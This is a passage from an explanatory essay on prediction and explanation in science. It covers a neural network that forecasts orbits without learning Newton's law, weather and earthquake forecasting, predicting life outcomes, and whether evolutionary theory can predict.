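A model of human memory ought to have human limits, even on unfamiliar tests. Centaur's builders could reply that a 256-digit memory test is far from anything in its training, and that is a fair defence of its predictions within familiar experiments. Namazova's result matters more to psychologists who hope to try out new experiments on Centaur before recruiting people, because they would need it to generate behaviour as well as predict the next choice.

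### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where a planet would go, and Newton later explained its path by a force. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict planets' positions had also learned the force that explains them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

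They reasoned that a network relying on Newton's mechanics would need to represent the masses of the bodies and the distance between them. It should then take only a little extra training to teach it the force on a planet. They gave it a small number of examples of forces and asked it to predict the rest, and it did badly. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind the network's answers. Newton's law has the form

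F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the distance plays no part. Each of the five samples produced a different formula. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses and positions.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call this the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. It is strong evidence that a model can predict almost perfectly without finding the law behind the data. But the result comes from one network trained only to predict positions, and a network can extend a planet's path without representing forces, as Kepler did. The result does not show that no predictive model could recover Newton's law.

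### Searching accurate models for explanations

Some researchers hope to discover explanations by examining how accurate models work. Posner and colleagues describe mixed results so far. Networks trained on protein sequences had internal features that match known biology, such as the sites where other molecules bind. But in networks trained on gene activity in single cells, the internal patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others. These networks also predicted the effects of altering a gene no better than simpler methods did.

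Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that post-hoc explanations have a limit that better models would not remove. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model's own calculations. Neither check compares how the model works with how the world works. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model can therefore give scientists only candidate hypotheses, which they need other evidence to test.

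In the Babylonian rule for Jupiter, the steps are longest between Capricorn and Taurus and change length abruptly at four boundaries. Someone who took the rule as a description of the planet would be right that Jupiter moves faster in one part of its orbit than in another, but wrong that its speed changes abruptly at the boundaries. The rule alone gives no way to tell which part is right.

Candidate hypotheses can still be useful. Equations suggested by symbolic regression led Shintani to look more closely at neighbouring contractile units in heated heart muscle cells. Measurements then showed how a nearly constant rhythm can coexist with chaotic movement in the individual units. Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simple theory of decision-making missed, then revised the theory until it predicted about as well as Centaur did. The revised theory is short enough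 for a psychologist to read and criticise.

Posner and colleagues want to go further and train networks to find mechanisms from the start. They define a mechanism as a set of variables and a function that governs how those variables change, and propose networks that build their predictions from a small library of mechanisms. This is a design proposal, so its success depends on whether networks trained this way recover laws that ordinary training misses.

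### Doing without explanations

Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued in 2008 that with enough data, scientists could stop looking for causes and rely on correlations. Posner and colleagues connect the current preference for purely predictive models with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argued that general methods that use more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge.

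A narrower version of this view is easier to defend. Oh and Jin accept that scientists can be justified in believing a reliable model's prediction without knowing how the model arrived at it. Shintani also allows that outside tests can support a claim about what an AI system does within stated limits. A biologist who needs a protein's shape to design a drug can use AlphaFold's prediction and check it in the laboratory. An explanation of how the protein folds would add little for that purpose.

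But the weather model failed on storms stronger than any in its training data, and the orbit network failed when the question changed from positions to forces. An explanation is most useful in such situations because it helps people work out what should happen in conditions they have never observed.

King adds that people choose a predictive model's problem, data and measure of success. The model does not usually propose hypotheses or design experiments to decide between them. King's own robot, Adam, did both in research on yeast genes. It stored rival hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments for which they predicted different results, and used the results to revise the probability of each hypothesis.

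## Why some questions can be forecast and others cannot

People who call a field unscientific because it "cannot predict anything" are usually comparing it with physics. Toulmin (1998), in *The Idol of Stability*, traces this habit to the founders of the social sciences, who took Newton's mechanics as their model. Laplace had imagined a calculator who knew the position and velocity of every atom and could compute everything that would happen afterwards. Toulmin argues that this was always a fantasy, and that economists and others who tried to match it were copying "a physics that never was".

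Physicists can forecast how much of a large radioactive sample will decay in a given time, but not when a particular atom will decay. Iodine-131, which doctors use to treat thyroid disease, has a half-life of eight days, so about half of any large sample decays in that time. Each atom has an even chance of lasting another eight days, whether it formed a minute ago or a month ago. Out of a million atoms, about 500,000 will be left after eight days, and the actual number will almost always be within 1,500 of that. For a fiftieth of a gram, the forecast is accurate to better than one part in a billion.

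Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) point out in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* that researchers can estimate the average outcome for a group of people well even when individual outcomes vary widely. So whether something can be forecast depends more on the question than on the discipline. Physics has an unusually large share of forecastable questions, partly because physicists can often choose to study systems that are largely free of outside disturbance.

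### Skill, horizon and detail

Someone who forecasts "no rain tomorrow" every day in a desert will nearly always be right, without knowing anything about the weather. Forecasters therefore measure skill, which is how much a forecast improves on a simple baseline. The baseline might be the long-run average for the date, or persistence, the assumption that tomorrow will be like today. A common measure of skill against the average is

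R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) ÷ (squared errors from always guessing the average),

with the errors added up over all the cases. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than the average score 0. The scale can mislead. An R² of 0.2 means that the typical error is √0.8, or about 89 per cent, of what it would be if the forecaster had always guessed the average.

A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it keeps a useful amount of skill. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) tracks the horizon of its own forecasts. Staff compare the forecast departures from normal with the actual ones and record how many days ahead the correlation falls below 80 per cent.

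How far ahead people can forecast also depends on how much detail they want. No forecaster can say which days next spring will be rainy, but Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts predicted the 2024 cooling of the tropical Pacific well. Averages over a large area or a long time are usually easier to forecast because many small chance variations cancel out.

### Errors that grow

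Chance limits how well we can forecast the behavior of a single atom. Other systems follow exact laws but still cannot be forecast far ahead, because a small error in the starting measurements grows until the forecast is useless.

Suppose a forecaster measures today's temperature with an error of half a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 degrees. Going from 0.5 to 8 takes four doublings, so the horizon is eight days. Instruments ten times better would cut the starting error to 0.05 degrees. Going from 0.05 to 8 takes about 7.3 doublings, or 14.6 days. The gain is

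2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days.

Each further tenfold improvement in measurement adds another 6.6 days. To forecast a year ahead, the forecaster would have to know today's temperature to within about 10⁻⁵⁴ degrees. Better measurement helps so little because the errors keep doubling. If they grew by a constant amount each day, the horizon would lengthen in proportion to the accuracy. A clock that gains one second a day is a minute fast after 60 days, and a clock ten times more accurate is a minute fast after 600.

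The real atmosphere may be harder to forecast than this example suggests. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features, such as single clouds, double faster than errors in large ones. If he was right, each improvement in the instruments would extend forecasts by less than the one before, and no instruments could extend them much beyond a few weeks.

### The three-body problem

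If a single planet circles the Sun, Newton's laws give a formula for its position at any time. With a third body, there is no general formula of that kind. Astronomers instead calculate the forces at one moment, use them to estimate where the bodies will be a short time later, and then calculate the forces again.

In 1885 King Oscar II of Sweden lent his name to a mathematics competition, and one of its questions was whether the solar system is stable. Henri Poincaré's work on the problem, which appeared in 1889, won a prize. According to Toulmin, Poincaré's analysis ended hope of a general solution and showed that some encounters between bodies have radically unpredictable outcomes.

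The lack of a formula is the smaller difficulty, since a computer can calculate the motion in small steps as accurately as needed. The larger difficulty is close encounters. Gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so when two bodies pass near each other, a slight difference in how near they pass greatly changes how they swing apart. That difference carries over into the next encounter and grows again. Anyone who follows this reasoning understands both the motion and why forecasts of it fail.

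How far ahead something can be forecast depends on how quickly errors grow. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to only about 150 metres in 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, in 100 million. Using the same law of gravity, astronomers can therefore forecast eclipses centuries ahead but cannot say where the Earth will be in its orbit 100 million years from now.

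### Interference, accidents and reactions

A forecaster also needs to know what will disturb the system from outside. Astronomers forecast the solar system so well in large part because almost nothing is near it. Tides are less isolated, since gales also change the water level, and the compiler of a tide table would have to forecast those too.

Some systems amplify early accidents. The mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that starts with one black ball and one white. Each time, someone draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is black, the chance that the next is black rises to two-thirds, and after two blacks it is three-quarters. After thousands of draws the proportion of black balls barely changes. At the start, every final proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so a forecaster can say nothing useful about it. After 100 draws,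 a forecaster can usually name it to within 10 percentage points. Radioactive decay is different, because one atom's decay does not alter the odds for the rest. Biologists disagree about how much of evolution resembles the urn.

People can also react to a forecast in ways that change the outcome. Announcing an eclipse does not change it, but the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948 how a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can make its depositors withdraw their money and so ruin it. A forecast can instead become wrong because it was published. Suppose 9,000 drivers plan to cross a bridge tomorrow, and for every 1,000 cars in the published forecast, 500 drivers decide to stay away. If the forecaster publishes 9,000, only 4,500 will come.

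An accurate forecast is still possible. The forecaster needs a number F that is still correct after drivers react to it, and solving F = 9,000 − 0.5F gives 6,000. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a number exists under fairly general conditions. But finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is often harder to learn than what they had planned to do. The same problem affects forecasts of epidemics, elections and political unrest.

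### Four decades of weather forecasts

Weather forecasters have an unusually good record of their own skill because they publish every day and soon find out whether they were right. *Geoscientists insist weather forecasting is more accurate than ever* (2019) reports figures from Richard Alley, Kerry Emanuel and Fuqing Zhang. A five-day forecast had become as accurate as a one-day forecast was in 1980, and a three-day hurricane warning was more accurate than a one-day warning had been 40 years earlier. If errors doubled every two days, cutting the starting error to a quarter would be enough to gain those four days, though better models of the atmosphere account for part of the gain. WMO's *Weather and Climate Forecasting* describes skilful ten-day forecasts as hardly more than a dream when ECMWF was established in the 1970s. ECMWF achieved them in February 2010.

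Haiden and colleagues found that the average error of ECMWF's six-day forecast had fallen to its lowest level yet in both hemispheres. In the south, the persistence baseline had also become slightly more accurate, so steadier weather probably helped. In the north, the forecasts improved even though persistence had become less accurate. The 80 per cent horizon showed no clear gain over the same period. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the errors of its new AI model are another 5 to 15 per cent lower in the medium range, but describes the year's seasonal skill as modest.

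Five-day weather forecasts were poor in 1980, but much of the failure was due to the instruments and models of the time. The poor forecasts therefore did not show that the weather is unpredictable beyond a day or two.

### The Parkfield earthquake

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield, a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in California, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, put the average interval at 21.9 years and offered a reason. Movement of the surrounding fault loads a stuck patch by about 2.8 centimetres a year, so if each earthquake releases 60 centimetres, the patch needs about 21 years to reload.

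The 1934 earthquake came about ten years early. Bakun and Lindh allowed for an occasional early earthquake and left 1934 out when they fitted a line through the dates. The line gave a date of January 1988, with a 95 per cent margin of 5.2 years either way, so they expected the next earthquake before 1993. Geologists installed instruments across the area to record it.

The Parkfield earthquake came on 28 September 2004. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that it had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected stretch of fault. Bakun and Lindh were right about the place and the size but wrong about the date by more than eleven years.

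Leaving out the 1934 earthquake had made the predicted date look far more certain than it was. With all six earthquakes in the same calculation, the estimate is 1983, and the margin widens to about 17 years either side. Even that range ends in 2000, four years before the earthquake came. To their credit, Bakun and Lindh had proposed a model that could be proved wrong. It allowed early earthquakes but no late ones, so the 2004 earthquake refuted it.

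Other simple models did no better. Under one, an earthquake comes as soon as the fault has built up as much slip as the last one released, so the next should have come long before 2004. Under another, a longer wait produces a bigger slip, so after 38 years the magnitude should have been well above 6.0. Some seismologists think that an earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 delayed the one at Parkfield, but only by a few years. In 1934 and 1966 a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before the main shock, but in 2004 the instruments picked up nothing unusual beforehand.

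Jackson and Kagan argue in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that a successful prediction would not have proved much, because an earthquake matching the general description was reasonably likely to happen by chance. They add that later versions of the model have more adjustable parts and so are harder to refute.

Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was not yet possible, and recommended working on forecasts of where and how strongly the ground will shake. Such forecasts already have some skill. Harris and Arrowsmith report that the shaking in 2004 agreed with existing formulas for how it weakens with distance, both in its typical strength and in how much it varied from place to place.

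### Predicting lives at fifteen

The Fragile Families study has followed several thousand children born in large American cities around 2000. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used its data for a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. Competitors saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted the rest. This was easier than a true forecast, in which nobody's outcome is known yet.

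Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Compared with guessing the average, this made the typical error about 11 per cent smaller for grades and hardship and 2 or 3 per cent smaller for the rest. The winners did only somewhat better than a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

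The organisers might by chance have chosen six unusually difficult outcomes. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Compared with a model that used only the single most useful variable, the chosen model improved R² by a median of 0.01.

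A few outcomes were much easier to predict, with an R² of 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But for height, a model using only the child's sex and height at nine did as well as the elaborate one. Scores that combine several survey questions were easier to predict than single answers, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02, as one would expect if accidents partly cancel out when answers are combined.

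Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. Bella had married parents with steady jobs and a happy childhood, but her father died after the age-nine survey, and she later dropped out of school. The models predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for Charles, but he reported 1.75. He was studying online that term from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

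These stories are plausible, but people told them in hindsight, and other children lose a parent without leaving school. The stories are better evidence that disruptive events are common than that any one event caused a particular result. They fit the point in *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) that a long gap between the data and the outcome leaves many random shocks unobserved.

### Weak theory or an unpredictable target

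A forecast can be poor because the forecasters' theory or data are weak, or because nobody could do much better that far ahead. Researchers had published more than 750 papers using the Fragile Families data, and Salganik and colleagues suggest three ways to reconcile that work with the poor forecasts made from the same data. Social scientists may understand children's lives poorly, prediction may be a bad measure of understanding, or their understanding may be correct but incomplete because it lacks an explanation of why outcomes are hard to predict. Astronomers have such an explanation for the three-body problem and can calculate how fast their errors will grow. Sociologists have nothing comparable yet, so they cannot simply assume that nobody could do much better.

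The teams in the competition used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another's than to the truth, so a better method would probably not have found much more in the same data. The result doesn't show how well they could have predicted with other data. Lundberg and colleagues call the noise in such predictions irreducible error, but it is irreducible only with the variables used. A survey taken during Charles's bad term, for example, could have asked where he was studying.

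If new information improves the predictions, the earlier ones failed at least partly because the forecasters lacked it. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some models used official registers covering about 6 million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382.

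The score, called F1, combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. For the best survey model, these shares were 91 and 66 per cent, which gives 2 × 0.91 × 0.66 ÷ (0.91 + 0.66), or 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59. Births were rarer in the register data, which lowers the score, but the survey model still scored higher after the researchers adjusted for this. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have a child and when, and a model using only those answers scored 0.64. Adding more people to the register data barely improved the register model after the first 100,000.

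Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much of the failure was due to chance. They simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions, and chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even a model given the first three facts scored only 0.86 to 0.94 on a group the size of the survey, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception, and 0.88 to 0.96 on one resembling the registers. These scores estimate the ceiling for real predictions. Predictions from the registers fell far below it, and intentions are an obvious omission from that data. The evidence of a shortfall is weaker for the survey, because its holdout group had only 395 people and, at the lower estimate of the ceiling, the margins of error for the score and the ceiling overlap. The true ceiling may also be lower, because the simulated people never changed their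 minds or lost a partner.

Weather forecasters can test their account of unpredictability by running the same model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs drift apart, and if the forecasters are right about how errors grow, the spread of the runs should match the size of the forecast errors. ECMWF checks this routinely, and Haiden and colleagues report that the 2024 version of its model partly corrected a tendency for the runs to spread too widely in the storm tracks.

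Seismologists have no equivalent for the date of the next Parkfield earthquake. They have only seven earthquakes to work from, the simple models of their timing have failed, and nobody can yet calculate the minimum uncertainty in a forecast of the date. The 2004 earthquake showed that the 1985 theory was wrong, but it did not show whether a better theory could predict the date.

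## What evolutionary theory can and cannot forecast

Since Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, biologists have had a good theory of how species change, whereas seismologists still have no good theory of when earthquakes will happen. But biologists cannot predict which species will be alive in a million years.

Darwin's theory of natural selection rests on three facts. The members of a population differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and in any given conditions some variants leave more offspring than others. When all three hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common. An organism's fitness is its capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment.

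### Survivors nobody could have picked

In 1959 Scriven argued in the journal *Science* that biologists can use evolutionary theory to explain survival that they could not have forecast. Leconte explains why in *The predictive capacity of biological theories*. Fitness is a relation between an organism and its environment, and the theory does not determine what the environment will be, so a biologist cannot forecast whose descendants will survive. Leconte's example is the dinosaurs, whose extinction nobody could have foreseen from a knowledge of biology. After the environment has changed and some species have died out, the biologist can work out why.

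The symmetry thesis holds that every full explanation could have served as a prediction. Its defenders can correctly answer that anybody who knew an asteroid was coming could have forecast trouble for large animals, but that knowledge would have come from astronomy. Scriven's argument also allows conditional predictions, for example that animals that can swim will do better than animals that can't if the plain floods for good.

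Ten years later Scriven, in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences*, added a case in which the environment is known. Radiation sometimes produces a mutation that the organism survives. A geneticist may be certain afterwards that radiation caused the mutation, but before any given exposure the sensible prediction is that no such mutation will occur. Scriven had concluded in 1959 that the purpose of evolutionary biology lay "in the tasks of explanation, not in those of prediction". Douglas quotes these words as a sign of how far philosophers were turning away from prediction.

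The zoologist Ernst Mayr agreed with him. Mayr (1961) quoted a claim by the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge that a theory can predict to the extent that it can describe and explain, and commented that no biologist would have said that. Nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago, would have guessed that most of the flourishing groups would die out and that an undistinguished branch would give rise to the mammals.

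But Mayr thought some of biology was predictable. Biologists can forecast most chemical reactions in a cell very accurately. They can forecast that slightly more than 500 of the next 1,000 babies will be boys, though not the sex of a particular unborn child. His most instructive case is an experiment by Thomas Park, who put two species of flour beetle together in sifted wheat flour. One species always wiped out the other. At 34°C and 70 per cent humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 24°C and 30 per cent humidity, *Tribolium confusum* won all 20. At 29°C and 70 per cent humidity, *castaneum* won 55 of 66.

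Mayr called the outcome in the intermediate conditions unpredictable. That is true of a single jar, but someone who had seen Park's results could forecast that *castaneum* would win roughly five jars in six. Mayr made a similar point about gases. Their laws hold because the number of molecules is enormous, and a sample of five or twenty would not obey them. He thought mechanics and biology differed largely in degree.

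He also wondered whether palaeontologists are really predicting when they correctly say what fossils a newly opened layer of rock will contain, since the animals died long ago. They are making a prediction, though not a forecast, and much of the evidence for evolution comes from predictions of this kind.

### Popper's verdict and his second thoughts

Popper made a more serious complaint in his 1974 autobiography. He wrote that Darwinism was not a testable scientific theory but a "metaphysical research programme", a framework that guides scientists towards good problems and good kinds of answer but is not itself tested. Dolbeault (2024), in *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?*, stresses that Popper questioned only whether natural selection was testable as the explanation of evolution, not whether species evolved from earlier ones. Popper did not mean the label as an insult, and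 he thought Darwin's explanation better than every rival.

Popper asked readers to imagine that the only life found on Mars is three species of bacteria. This would not refute Darwinism, because its defenders would say that only these three were well enough adapted to survive. They would say the same if there were one species, or none. So the theory does not predict that life will become varied, and Popper inferred that it cannot really explain why life on Earth is varied.

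A general theory can be testable without predicting particular outcomes on its own. Newton's laws are compatible with a star that has one planet, eight or none, and astronomers test them by adding facts about a particular system. Biologists likewise need facts about a particular population to test evolutionary theory.

Popper granted that the theory of natural selection makes one real prediction, that evolution is gradual, but added that rival theories predict this too. He was right that observing gradual change does little to favour natural selection, since the likelihood ratio between two theories that both predict it is close to 1.

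He also suspected the theory of being almost circular. If "the fittest" means "those that survive", then "the fittest survive" is true by definition. In a thought experiment of Scriven's, lightning kills one of two identical twins, and the other goes on to have children. The survivor left more offspring but was no fitter, so "the fittest" should not mean "those that survive". In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, the number of offspring an organism is disposed to leave in its environment, just as a fair coin is disposed to land heads half the time whatever it does on the next toss. On this definition the claim that a variant is fitter can be false, and researchers can test it by letting many carriers compete with many non-carriers.

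In 1978 Popper announced that he had changed his mind about whether natural selection is testable, but Dolbeault argues that his view changed very little. Popper now said we can test the claim that all features arose because they helped their owners survive, and that the peacock's tail refutes it. Darwin had explained such tails by sexual selection, in which a feature spreads because it helps its owner win mates. According to Dolbeault, Popper still considered the wider theory, which includes sexual selection, hardly testable.

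Experiments have since made that position difficult to hold. In 1982 Malte Andersson reported cutting the half-metre tails of some long-tailed widowbirds in Kenya and gluing the pieces onto others. The males with lengthened tails attracted more nesting females than the rest. If the females had ignored the tails, that would have been evidence against Darwin's explanation for this species. It is still hard to test a story about why a feature first appeared in the distant past, because critics can often tell another "just-so" story that fits equally well.

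### Two defences of the theory

The biologist Mary Williams replied to Scriven and Mayr in the 1970s by stating natural selection as a set of axioms and deriving testable predictions from them. Leconte reports that she compared populations of organisms with the populations of molecules in statistical physics. The theory yields predictions about groups, and difficulties arise when people want predictions about individuals.

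Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist, thought Williams had conceded too much by treating successful prediction as the justification for the theory. In *Domains, Deduction, the Predictive Method, and Darwin*, he points out that scientists can support a general claim in two ways. They can derive predictions from it and check them, in which case a failure counts against the claim but a success does not prove it. Or they can derive the claim from assumptions they have already checked, in which case the claim is true if the assumptions are. He thought most of the justification for evolutionary theory was of the second kind. To critics who called the argument a tautology, he replied that they should then find mathematics equally unsatisfactory.

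Van Valen is right that someone who has measured variation, inheritance and differences in number of offspring in a population has good reason to expect it to evolve, without waiting for a surprising prediction to come true. But this deduction holds only where its assumptions do, and it does not show that selection, rather than chance, produced any particular feature. Biologists have to test that case by case.

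Leconte has a different objection to Williams, that real predictions in biology seldom follow from the axioms of one theory. For example, David Stern and Virginie Orgogozo combined published cases in which geneticists had found the mutation behind an evolved difference with knowledge of how embryos develop. In fruit flies many genes influence where bristles grow, but their effects pass through one gene, *scute*, which switches bristle development on or off. Stern and Orgogozo predicted that evolutionary changes would repeatedly involve genes in such positions, because a mutation there can change bristles without disturbing much else. They admitted that their account of the fly was an explanation after the event, so it still needs testing on other features.

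### Ninety-four generations

Natural selection does support numerical forecasts when somebody supplies the numbers. Suppose 1 per cent of a large bacterial population carries a variant, and carriers leave 5 per cent more offspring in each generation than the rest. The odds that a randomly chosen bacterium carries the variant start at 1 to 99, and every generation multiplies them by 1.05. The variant makes up half the population when the odds reach 1 to 1, so the number of generations n satisfies

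1.05ⁿ = 99, which gives n = ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05 = 4.595 ÷ 0.0488 ≈ 94.

A variant with a 5 per cent reproductive advantage takes about 94 generations to spread from 1 to 50 per cent of a population, and another 94 to reach 99 per cent. A modest error in the estimated advantage changes the timing but not the outcome. With a 4 per cent advantage the variant reaches half the population in about 117 generations, and with 6 per cent in about 79.

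Chance matters much more when a variant is new. J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that the line of a single mutant with a small advantage will probably die out. With a 5 per cent advantage, the mutant has about one chance in ten of spreading. Once 10,000 bacteria in a million carry the variant, chance differences in their survival and reproduction nearly cancel out, and its spread can be forecast reliably.

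The forecast is safe only as long as the 5 per cent advantage stays the same. By generation 47 the variant has reached about 9 per cent of the population. Suppose the temperature then changes and carriers begin to leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than the rest. Each generation now multiplies the odds by 0.95, and after another 47 generations the variant is down to 0.9 per cent, slightly rarer than when it started. The forecaster's arithmetic was correct, but the forecaster was wrong about the temperature, which is the kind of fact that Scriven said the theory does not supply.

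Peter and Rosemary Grant watched natural selection act on finches on Daphne Major, in the Galápagos. In the drought of 1977 the birds ate most of the small seeds, and those with deeper beaks survived better because they could crack the large, hard ones. To forecast a trait's average in the next generation, biologists multiply the difference between the survivors' average and the earlier average by the trait's heritability, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly offspring resemble their parents in that trait. If the survivors' beaks are on average 0.5 millimetres deeper than the population's were before the drought, and the heritability is 0.8, their offspring's beaks should be about 0.4 millimetres deeper than that earlier average. The Grants found that such forecasts worked well. But heavy rains in 1983 left the island covered in small seeds, and selection then favoured smaller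 birds. In 2002, after 30 years of measurements, the Grants concluded that nobody could have forecast at the start what the birds would be like at the end.

Other predictions concern the outcome selection will settle on, not when it will get there. Some wasps lay their eggs in a host insect, and the young mate with one another before the females fly off. In 1967 William Hamilton calculated what proportion of a mother's offspring should be sons in these conditions. A mother who is alone on a host needs only enough sons to fertilise her own daughters, since any more would compete with their brothers. If other females lay there too, her sons can also mate with the others' daughters, so she benefits from having more sons. For n mothers, the best proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers, two-fifths for five and nearly half when there are many. Biologists have found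 that females of several species do lay a larger share of sons when more of them share a host, though the proportions often match Hamilton's figures only roughly.

### A moth, a fish and some footprints

In 1862 Darwin described an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur nearly a foot long. He predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue ten or eleven inches long. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had independently discovered natural selection, told naturalists in 1867 to look for it as confidently as astronomers had looked for Neptune. Walter Rothschild and Karl Jordan described a suitable hawkmoth from the island in 1903 and named it *praedicta*. In the 1990s Lutz Wasserthal first documented the moth feeding from the orchid and carrying its pollen.

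The discovery is good evidence that something drinks from the spur, but weaker evidence that natural selection made the spur long. The Duke of Argyll, a critic of Darwin, saw the flower as a work of design, and a believer in design would also expect it to have a visitor. Darwin's explanation was more specific. A moth with a tongue too long for the spur can drink without pressing its head against the flower, so it picks up little pollen, and plants with longer spurs therefore leave more seed. In 1988 L. Anders Nilsson tested this by shortening the spurs of Scandinavian orchids. The altered flowers set fewer fruits, as Darwin's account implies.

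The best-known recent success is the discovery of the fossil fish *Tiktaalik*. By the 1990s palaeontologists had fish with sturdy, bony fins from rocks about 380 million years old, and animals with legs and toes from rocks about 365 million years old. Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and Farish Jenkins looked for exposed river deposits of intermediate age and chose Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic. They began work there in 1999 and found *Tiktaalik* in 2004, in rocks about 375 million years old. It had scales and fins like a fish, but also a flat head, a neck that could move separately from the shoulders, and fin bones that could bend like a wrist.

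In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues reported footprints from a quarry at Zachełmie in Poland, in rocks some 390 million years old. Some of the prints seem to show toes. If animals with legs made them, legs had evolved about 15 million years before *Tiktaalik* lived, and *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of a group that had already given rise to walking animals. Shubin's team would then have found the kind of fish they were looking for partly because such fish lasted a long time, and not because the change took place 375 million years ago. Some palaeontologists think fish made the marks while feeding or nesting.

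*Tiktaalik* is still evidence for common descent despite the footprints, because if fish and land animals had separate origins, there would be no reason to expect a creature with that mixture of features anywhere. It is poor evidence about the date. Eugène Dubois also found what he was looking for while relying on a mistaken belief. He thought humans had arisen in tropical Asia, so he went to the Dutch East Indies in 1887 to look for human ancestors. In 1891 he found the first known *Homo erectus*, on Java, but later fossils showed that the human line began in Africa.

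Ants are a third fossil case. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* describes how biologists can work out which features of modern ants are recent and so predict a transitional form not yet seen. In 1967, E. O. Wilson and two colleagues described such a form from New Jersey amber, with a mixture of wasp and ant features.

Predictions can also concern events much older than fossils of this sort. *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory* (Winther 2009) examines Lynn Margulis's account of complex cells, such as those of animals and plants. These cells contain mitochondria, small bodies that supply energy and have some DNA of their own. Margulis thought that mitochondria descended from bacteria that had once lived independently, while her rivals thought that they had formed inside the cell. She predicted in 1975 that the DNA of such bodies would resemble that of free-living microbes.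 If her rivals were right, mitochondrial DNA should instead be closest to the DNA in the cell's own nucleus. Later sequencing confirmed her prediction.

Winther counts this as a success for the theory of natural selection. But he also notes that both sides appealed to selection, so the result cannot favour selection over any alternative. The result does support Margulis's claim about ancestry. One of her 15 predictions, that the whip-like tails of some complex cells also began as bacteria, was still undecided when Winther wrote, and most biologists now reject it.

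### Replaying the tape

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding life to the time of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian deposit of sea-animal fossils some 508 million years old, and letting it run again. He thought every replay would turn out differently and almost none would produce anything like humans. Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the same fossils, came to the opposite view. Squid and vertebrates evolved very similar eyes independently, and he took many such cases to mean that only a few designs work well.

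Beatty pointed out in 2006 that Gould had conflated the claim that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes with the claim that outcomes depend on what happened earlier. Nobody can rerun 508 million years of evolution, but biologists can test both claims on a small scale.

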